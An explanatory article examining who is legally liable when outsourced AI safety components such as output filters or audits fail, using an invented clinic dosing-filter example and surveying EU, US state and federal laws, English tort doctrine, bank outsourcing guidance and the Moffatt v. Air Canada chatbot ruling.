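# Who is liable when AI safety work is outsourced to third-party vendors

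## Who does the safety work in an AI product, and what a liability gap is

Organisations that use artificial intelligence seldom build all of it themselves. A hospital, bank or school may license a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) from one company, buy a filter that screens the model's answers from another, and pay a third to test the result. Outsourcing safety work in this way is ordinary commercial practice, just as a building contractor hires a fire-alarm firm. The legal difficulty comes when a bought-in part fails and someone is harmed, because the organisation that faces the public, the firm that sold the part and the firm that vouched for it may each be able to argue that another of them should pay.

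Organisations often buy AI from outside suppliers, and at least in finance the practice has grown. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that outside suppliers accounted for a third of AI uses at the firms surveyed, up from 17% two years earlier. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covered US hospitals that used AI to predict things such as a patient's risk of readmission. In 2024, 80% of them used tools from the company that supplies their electronic records, 52% used tools from other outside developers, and 50% used their own tools. Neither survey counted safety components separately, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how much safety work comes from outside.

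### The parties in the chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's AI activities, and calls the recipient downstream. One company often holds several positions. For example, OpenAI develops models, supplies them to other firms and runs its own chatbot. Six parties matter for questions of liability.

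The model provider is the company furthest upstream. It develops a general AI model and supplies it to others who build on it. Its safety work covers both the model and the service around it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models describes real-time safeguards that may block some outputs and a team that monitors for misuse. It also puts conditions on customers. If the model recommends a medical treatment "including dose", a qualified person must review the recommendation before a patient receives it and remains responsible for its accuracy. The patient must also be told that AI produced it. The rule doesn't cover general health information that nobody has applied to a particular patient. Anthropic's help page *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude* calls safety "a shared responsibility", warns that the company's features "are not failsafe" and describes committed customers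 as a second line of defence.

The application builder turns the general model into a product for a particular job. It writes the standing instructions, connects the model to a company's records and decides what the product may do. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, yet they do the tailoring for the settings where harm actually happens. (Reed and colleagues call this party the "deployer". The EU's AI Act gives that name to the organisation that uses the finished system, which is the commoner sense.)

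A safety-tool vendor sells a component or service meant to prevent harm, such as an output filter, a threat detector or a monitoring service. Amazon's cloud business, for example, sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the tool can block topics the customer names, screen for hateful or violent content, mask personal details, and check an answer against a source document or a set of logical rules. The customer chooses how strict the filter should be and tests the settings. If the filter misses something, the fault may therefore lie with the vendor that built it or the customer that set it up.

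Evaluators test or audit an AI system from outside and report on it. A certifier is an evaluator that issues a certificate, and a notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess whether products meet EU safety rules. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of it. The roadmap also describes the quality of the assurance sold as unclear. Clients sometimes withhold information that evaluators need, often citing commercial confidentiality.

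The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work, such as an employer, clinic or school. It decides what the system is for, trains the staff who use it and monitors how it performs. This work is uneven. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI monitored or evaluated it after installation, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. 74% reported that several entities within the hospital or health system were accountable for evaluation, so responsibility can already be divided before an outside supplier is involved.

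The injured person is at the end of the chain and had no part in making the system. Usually that person has dealt only with the deployer and could not name the other companies.

Deployers have several reasons to buy in safety work. Specialist firms are more efficient, which Cen and colleagues give as the reason such supply chains arise. Many deployers also lack the skills in house. The filters that come with a commercial model are general, and *Fence*, a 2026 paper on specialised filters, describes them as a foundational layer on which an application needs further guardrails. Testing also has to fit the application, because a clinic can tolerate far less made-up information in an answer than an internal helpdesk can, and connecting a model to existing records and procedures creates new points of failure. For those reasons, *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report from the AI Verify Foundation,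 a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, argued for testing whole applications as well as the models inside them. The foundation's pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Outside testing also provides a judgement from someone other than the deployer.

### An invented example: the clinic and its dosing filter

Suppose an online clinic runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions. This example and its figures are invented. The clinic licenses the underlying model from a model provider and built the application itself, so it is both application builder and deployer. It pays a safety-tool vendor €120,000 a year for a filter meant to block unsafe dosing advice. An evaluator has examined and certified the whole system. The filter then lets wrong advice through, patients act on it, and their losses come to €10 million, about 83 times the filter's annual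 price.

### The legal terms

The patients' most likely claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty of care. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or group. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, recently restated these basics of English law in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which carries weight but does not bind the courts. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a claimant must show a duty of care, a failure to meet the required standard, and foreseeable harm caused by that failure. The taskforce saw no conceptual reason why negligence should not apply to AI.

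Under strict liability, a party is liable without proof that it was careless. Claims over defective products are the usual example, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software. A claimant still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

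A party that has paid an injured person may have recourse, the right to recover a share from others at fault. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The trust cannot avoid liability to the patient by blaming the developer, because it owes the patient a duty that it cannot delegate, but it can pay and then seek a contribution from the developer. Contracts between the companies often change these rights. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. If the vendor had indemnified the clinic without limit and could afford to honour the promise, the vendor would ultimately bear the €10 million.

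Other terms come up in the argument over who ought to pay. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the clinic's case that might be the vendor, which could correct the filter for all its customers at once, or the clinic, which could have had a pharmacist check every message that mentioned a dose. A gatekeeper is a private party, such as an auditor, that can block misconduct by withholding a service or approval its client needs. A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses one that would give immunity in exchange for measures such as third-party audits. Privacy law separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

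### Four ways to escape liability

A liability gap exists when a party whose failure contributed to harm cannot be held liable for it, even if the victims are fully compensated. If the clinic pays its patients the full €10 million and the vendor that sold the faulty filter pays nothing, there is still a gap, because the vendor is best placed to fix the filter but has lost nothing by its failure. If the clinic goes bankrupt and cannot pay either, the patients bear the loss.

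A party may escape liability because it owes the injured person no legal duty. The evaluator agreed with the clinic to run tests and write a report, but it may not have had a duty to take care for patients who never saw the certificate. If neither a statute nor a court imposes that duty, the patients have no claim against the evaluator, even if the audit was careless. The duty may differ between suppliers. According to Burges Salmon, the taskforce regards developers of narrowly targeted applications as more exposed to liability than developers of general models. On that reasoning, the vendor of a dosing filter, who knows exactly what danger the filter is meant to stop, is more exposed than the company that trained the model.

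An injured person may also have no claim because the duty is owed to somebody else. The vendor promised the clinic a working filter, but the patients generally cannot sue on that promise because, under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can. As Lawfare recounts, in the 19th century privity limited most claims over dangerous products to people who had a contract with the seller, until the American case of *MacPherson v. Buick* opened the way to negligence claims by others early in the 20th. The patients can therefore try to sue the vendor in negligence, but they cannot enforce the terms the clinic negotiated, which may well require more than reasonable care. Duties that only a regulator can enforce have a similar effect, since a fine on the vendor does not compensate a patient.

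Even if the vendor owes the patients a duty and they can sue, they may be unable to prove fault, because a filter can miss something without anyone having been careless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. One direction is easy to see, because a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm. Where no such algorithm exists, a filter that stops everything forbidden must also stop infinitely many permissible answers. Some policies can still be enforced exactly. A filter could reliably stop every message containing a drug name from a fixed list, and a miss there would look like bad workmanship. "Unsafe dosing advice" is much harder to define, since a safe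 dose for one patient can be dangerous for another and the filter may know nothing about either patient.

The other companies in the chain make proof harder still. The vendor can say that the clinic set the filter too loosely. The model provider, if its terms resemble Anthropic's, can say that a clinician should have reviewed any individual dose. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which upstream and downstream firms can each plausibly blame the other. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) reports the same pattern in hiring software, where each party can claim to comply with the rules while the combined system discriminates. Reed and colleagues note that a risk may arise only when several firms' components interact, and may stay hidden from the companies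 themselves until the system is in use. They add that a firm that monitors closely produces the evidence that would make it liable, so it may prefer not to monitor closely.

English law has a partial answer. When several wrongdoers together cause harm that none would have caused alone, a court may accept a material contribution from each as enough to establish causation. The taskforce gives the example, retold by Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, of two plants that negligently discharge waste and together push a river's pollution over a threshold. The patients would still have to show that each defendant had done something wrong.

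Finally, a party that is plainly at fault may be unable to pay, or may not have to. Say the vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, or €120,000. If the clinic pays the patients €10 million and recovers €120,000 from the vendor, it bears the remaining €9.88 million itself. The cap binds the clinic, which agreed to it, but in principle the patients can still sue the vendor for the full sum if they overcome the earlier obstacles. Even then, a small vendor with few assets and no insurance may not be worth suing.

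There are five views on who should be responsible when outsourced safety work fails. One is that the deployer should be responsible for everything it buys. The others are that model and tool suppliers should be liable as manufacturers, that evaluators and certifiers should be liable as gatekeepers, that evaluators should be licensed instead of sued, and that vendors should have direct legal duties like those of data processors. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether contracts really move the cost to the supplier at fault, whether an injured person can prove a vendor was careless, who has been held responsible when bought-in safety systems failed, and whether the threat of liability or independence from the client does more to make auditors accurate.

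## What current AI laws ask of deployers and of their suppliers

Seven laws in the European Union and the United States bear on how duties are divided between deployers and their suppliers. Two of them, New York City's law on hiring tools and a US federal rule on discrimination in health care, put duties on deployers and none on their suppliers, which critics often say of AI regulation in general. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the company that builds a system, and laws in California and New York State bind only the developers of the most advanced models. Safety-tool vendors and evaluators have fewer duties than the other companies in the chain, although the EU added duties for some vendors in July 2026. None of the seven laws gives an injured person a new claim for damages.

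### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

For these systems, the Act divides duties between the deployer and the "provider", meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The maker of a hiring tool is a provider even if it licensed the underlying model from another company. Under Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider must meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It must also run a quality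 management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and correct or withdraw it if it falls short.

The deployer's duties are lighter. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses such a system on them. A deployer that did all of this with a faulty system would normally have complied with the Act, and the provider would be in breach.

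These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities they depend on were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of 2 August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the Act will not apply to most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, and a provider may keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. A hospital or employer could therefore buy a system in late 2027 and use it for years without the high-risk rules binding it or its supplier. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

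According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case includes general-purpose systems, so a firm that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties for that use. The clinic in the invented example built its own chatbot and would be the provider from the start. If the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the clinic will have both the provider's and the deployer's duties from August 2028. If it does not, the high-risk rules probably won't apply to it, and neither the clinic nor the vendor that sold it the dosing filter will have duties under them.

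When a deployer takes over as provider in this way, the original provider no longer has that role for the system but must still help. It must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do with a sentence in its terms of use.

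#### Vendors of tools and components

Article 25(4) requires anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with that system's provider. This includes vendors of safety tools, such as a filter built into a high-risk medical chatbot. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list, so a company that supplies only the model is now clearly included.

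Article 25(4) requires the vendor to inform and assist, but not to supply a filter that works. The agreement is with the system's provider, so a deployer that buys a finished high-risk system and adds its own filter has no right to such an agreement, unless the filter changes the system enough to make the deployer its new provider. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. If the clinic had downloaded a free and open-source filter instead of buying one, the filter's developers would have owed it nothing under this article.

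Before July 2026 the Act also set no specific fine for breaking Article 25(4). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the stronger supply-chain rules were in none of the EU institutions' opening positions and emerged only in the final negotiations. Under the amended Act, breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies. A vendor with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000, and the money would go to public funds.

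It is less clear which vendors can be fined. The new clause covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A company that sells a trained classifier under its own name is probably the provider of an AI system, even if that system isn't high-risk, so regulators could fine it. A company that sells a plain list of forbidden drug names is probably not an operator, because a word list is not AI. It would still have to sign the written agreement, but regulators could not fine it under this clause for refusing. The courts have yet to rule on this reading.

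The 2026 amendments also redefined "safety component" to cover any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, which seems to include a dosing filter. If the filter is AI and forms part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, it may be a high-risk system in its own right. But Article 25(3) makes the product's manufacturer the provider of such a component when the component goes on the market under the manufacturer's name. The vendor would then be an ordinary supplier again, required only to make the written agreement.

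#### Evaluators

Notified bodies are the only evaluators with a full set of duties under the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that they must be independent of both the provider and the operator of the system they assess. National authorities can fine them up to the same €15 million or 3% for breaking the rules on how they work. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission becomes responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model, and must give the work to notified bodies. If a notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. The Act also requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

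Notified bodies have a narrow role, however. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can need one, and even the makers of regulated products can sometimes assess themselves against published standards. A firm that a bank hires to attack its chatbot, or that sells a general "responsible AI" certificate, is not a notified body. It may still have to agree in writing to cooperate with its client under Article 25(4), because an explanatory recital in the Act lists model testing and evaluation among the work that third parties do for providers. But no rule in the Act makes a careless report by such a firm a breach in itself.

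#### Model providers

Article 53 has applied to companies that develop general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, these companies must keep technical documentation for the authorities. They must also give firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. A school or employer that uses the finished product has no right to this information under the article. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

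Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the Commission's power to enforce the rules against them began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The model provider is therefore the only supplier in this chain that an EU regulator can already penalise for failing to inform its customers.

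#### A rule about failed safeguards

From 2 December 2026, a new provision of the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system was meant for this. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. The recitals' examples of suitable safeguards include guardrails that screen users' requests and filters that classify content, both of which safety-tool vendors sell.

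If the provider buys such a filter and it proves inadequate, the provider is in breach. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The filter's vendor has no duty under the ban. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the banned material, and the recitals confirm that using a poorly safeguarded system for lawful work is not a breach. This is nearly the reverse of the critics' complaint, since the upstream company, rather than the deployer, is liable for the missing safeguard.

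Under the EU AI Act, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation. The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so they have to claim under national law, including the rules that will implement the revised Product Liability Directive.

### Two American laws that bind only the deployer

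New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to score, rank or classify job candidates, where the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. They may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer or agency must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city.

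The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Using a tool for ten days without an audit could therefore cost an employer up to $14,000. The company that made the tool faces no penalty, even though it is the one able to change the tool. Vendors often commission an audit to show to customers, which the city's guidance permits, but the employer remains responsible for having a valid one.

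The auditor has no duties of its own either. Under the city's rules, an auditor isn't independent if it helped develop or distribute the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. If the auditor isn't independent, the audit doesn't count and the employer is in violation. The law sets no penalty for a careless calculation by an independent auditor. Candidates keep any existing right to sue over discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't entitle them to damages for a missing audit.

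The federal health rule, 45 CFR 92.210, is structured the same way. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued it in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler scoring formulas. Hospitals, insurers and other funded bodies must make reasonable efforts to find the tools they use that take race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025.

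A software developer falls under the rule only if it receives federal funding itself. But the department said in 2024 that, in judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination and whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended. A hospital that asked for information about possible discrimination and was refused would therefore be in a better position than one that never asked, though neither could use the rule to make the developer answer.

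Another federal rule does require some vendors to disclose information about their tools. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers of certified health software must supply a "model card" with any predictive tool they include, covering its intended use, known risks, training data and outside validation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed revising that requirement as part of a plan to drop 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and change seven others. The existing requirement applies only to tools that come with certified software, and the survey by Chang and colleagues showed that many hospitals also use tools from other developers.

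Because the 2024 rule is a regulation, the department can amend or withdraw it without an act of Congress, but Section 1557 would remain in force. Patients can sue a funded hospital under that section for intentional discrimination, and courts have disagreed about whether they can also sue over a neutral practice that has unequal effects. A patient probably could not win damages simply because the hospital had failed to look for risky tools.

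### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state repealed it and enacted a much narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists the duty of care among the obligations removed.

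The new act covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The deployer must give notice that it uses such technology. If the outcome is bad for the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask for incorrect data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The developer must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations to deployers, give them instructions for monitoring it, and tell them about significant updates.

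The act defines "developer" more broadly than most laws of this kind. The definition includes a company that makes a component designed or marketed for use in such a system, unless the component ends up there without the company's knowledge. So a vendor that sells a bias-correction module for hiring software would count. But the documentation duty covers systems "developed by the developer", and it's unclear whether a company that made only one part has developed the system. The state's attorney general can clarify the act by rule.

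Other safety products fall outside the act. It excludes firewalls, anti-malware and spam filters by name, and it doesn't count content moderation, cybersecurity or fraud prevention among the decisions it regulates. It also doesn't cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its terms of use prohibit them, which gives model providers a simple way to avoid the act. Most health-care organisations are exempt from the main duties except when they act as employers. An evaluator that only tests a system and reports on it is not a developer and has no duties under the act.

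Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Companies first get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of one full-time post for the first year. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but LawFuel reported that a court had paused enforcement while the AI company xAI challenges the law, possibly until some time after the state finishes writing its rules.

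The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but when they bring a discrimination claim under existing state law, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* contrasts the division of fault with the joint and several liability of the 2024 law, under which a claimant could collect the whole sum from either company. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 40% at fault. If each company owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the claimant gets $60,000.

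The act also voids contract terms that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. An employer can't use an indemnity to pass the cost of its own unlawful conduct to the vendor, and a vendor can't pass its share to the employer unless the employer used the tool in a way the vendor never intended. Both may still insure themselves. Of the seven laws, only this one directly restricts how the companies divide losses by contract, and only for discrimination.

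### California and New York State

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, not to deployers. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also notify the state of serious safety incidents. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

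SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It places no duty on the evaluators, and if a developer misdescribes their findings, the developer breaks the law. The act also deals with catastrophic risks, which are far from the clinic's kind of harm. A catastrophic risk means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon. Patients who took a wrong dose could not sue under the act and would gain little from the disclosures it requires.

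New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature replaced a test based on computing power with the same $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general enforces the act, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that it authorises no private lawsuits. An earlier draft would have required third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version omits them. Illinois's SB 315 does require such audits.

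Under these two laws and the EU's rules on models, the largest model providers answer to more regulators for their safety work than any tool vendor or independent tester does. These rules do not strengthen an injured person's legal position against those providers.

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, is the only one of the seven that applies in an injured person's own lawsuit whatever the type of harm. It stops a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it creates no duty. In a Californian version of the clinic's case, neither the clinic, the model provider, nor a vendor whose filter was itself AI could argue that the AI had acted on its own. The act leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation and foreseeability and evidence that someone else was at fault, so the clinic and the vendor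 could still blame each other. An evaluator that only wrote a report would usually be outside the act, since it did not develop, modify or use the AI that caused the harm.

"No duty" in the table means that the law in question imposes none. The general law of negligence may still apply.

| Law | Deployer | Application builder | Model provider | Safety-tool vendor | Evaluator | Injured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
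| EU AI Act | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, report (high-risk, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Full technical and assessment duties (high-risk, same dates) | Inform builders (since August 2025); written agreement if its model is in a high-risk system | Written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system; free open-source tools exempt | Notified bodies: independence and procedure. Others: at most a written agreement | May complain to a regulator; no damages |
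| NYC Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, publication, notice | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty, but must be independent for the audit to count | Existing discrimination claims only |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (2024 rule) | Find tools that may discriminate and reduce the risk | No duty unless federally funded | No duty unless federally funded | No duty unless federally funded | No duty unless federally funded | Section 1557 claim against the funded body |
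| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027, enforcement on hold) | Notice, explanation, human review | Documentation and update notices | Same, if it markets the model for covered decisions | Counts as a developer if it knowingly makes a component for a covered system; no duty for content moderation or cybersecurity | No duty | Existing discrimination claims, with fault divided |
| California SB 53 | No duty | No duty | Publish safety framework, report incidents (largest developers) | No duty | No duty | No claim |
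| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No duty | No duty | Publish safety framework, report incidents (largest developers) | No duty | No duty | No claim |
| California AB 316 | No duty; cannot blame the AI's autonomy | No duty; same bar | No duty; same bar | No duty; same bar if its tool is AI | No duty; usually outside the act | No new claim, but one defence fewer to overcome |

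## The case for holding the deployer responsible for everything it buys

New York City's hiring law and the US health-care rule put all their duties on the deployer. Supporters of deployer responsibility would go further. When outsourced safety work fails, they would have the deployer compensate the injured person in full, whichever company made the mistake, and then settle with its suppliers. In the invented example, the patients would claim their €10 million from the clinic without needing to know about the filter vendor.

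The clinic exposed the patients to the risk by choosing to let a chatbot answer medical questions, picking the filter and deciding how strict to make it. It also knows who its patients are and can switch the chatbot off as soon as something goes wrong. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quotes the software company Salesforce as saying that the customer, not Salesforce, knows "what the risk of harm is". Salesforce has an interest in the answer because it sells to deployers, but its point is fair for the general, customisable tools it was describing. The point is weaker for a specialised tool such as the dosing filter.

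Deployer responsibility is also simpler for the injured person. Commenters told NTIA that people harmed by an AI system may not know that anyone used one, and that finding the company that introduced a fault can be hard even when the harm is obvious. The clinic has the contracts, settings and logs, so it is much better placed to work out which supplier failed. A supplier's bankruptcy also wouldn't reduce the damages patients recover, as it can under Colorado's new law.

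### Duties that a firm cannot pass to a contractor

In English law, a firm that takes care to hire a competent independent contractor is normally not liable for the contractor's negligence. A non-delegable duty is an exception. The firm may hire someone else to do the work, but it remains liable if they do it carelessly.

The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty. Under Lord Sumption's judgment, such duties are owed mainly to vulnerable or dependent people who are in the defendant's care and have no control over how it looks after them. The contractor must also have been negligent in the very task that the defendant had taken on. The clinic's patients would therefore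 still have to prove that the filter vendor had been negligent, but they could sue the clinic instead of the vendor.

The duty may not cover a filter. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for the negligence of an outside laboratory to which it had sent a sample. The clinic would argue that a filter is more like a laboratory test than a swimming teacher. Its patients would reply that the chatbot's advice was the care they had come for.

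Employment law has a closer precedent for bought-in products. In 1959 the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable to a worker who lost the sight of an eye when a tool splintered, because the employer had bought it from a reputable supplier and could not have found the defect. Parliament reversed that result with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, which treats the employer as negligent too if a third party's fault makes work equipment defective, even if nobody can identify the third party. The employer can still seek to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for AI would make the clinic liable for a carelessly built filter, however carefully it had chosen the vendor.

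### How bank regulators treat outsourcing

US bank regulators already hold banks responsible for work they outsource. The *Interagency Guidance on Third Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in 2023, states that using an outside firm "does not diminish" a bank's responsibility to operate safely and lawfully. A bank that buys its fraud detection therefore answers to its regulator for how well the detection works, just as if it had done the work in-house.

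In September 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are open until 16 December and that the agencies will withdraw the 2023 text once the new one is final. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. But the regulators would expect banks to check suppliers less. A bank could accept a supplier that doesn't allow site visits or can't share some information, if it judged that other factors made up for this. It could also use reviews by auditors, consultants or a group of banks.

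The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, advises banks to validate the models they buy even when the vendor withholds the code, data or methods. This includes understanding how the model was designed and comparing its output with what later happens. A bank can do some of this without the vendor's help, for example by comparing a credit model's predictions with actual defaults.

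The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to a bank's chatbot, though it might apply to a conventional classifier that screens the chatbot's answers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed some of these uses in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general and lists vendor risk among the framework's 16 components. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's position is that the technology doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

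None of these documents is binding in itself or gives a bank's customers a right to compensation, although regulators can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The documents are therefore better evidence that a deployer can be made to supervise its suppliers than that it should pay for all their mistakes. Even in banking, the deployer is not the only company accountable to regulators, who also have some direct powers over banks' vendors.

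### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

One of the first rulings on a company's liability for its chatbot was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada then refused a partial refund.

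Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on to their detriment. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

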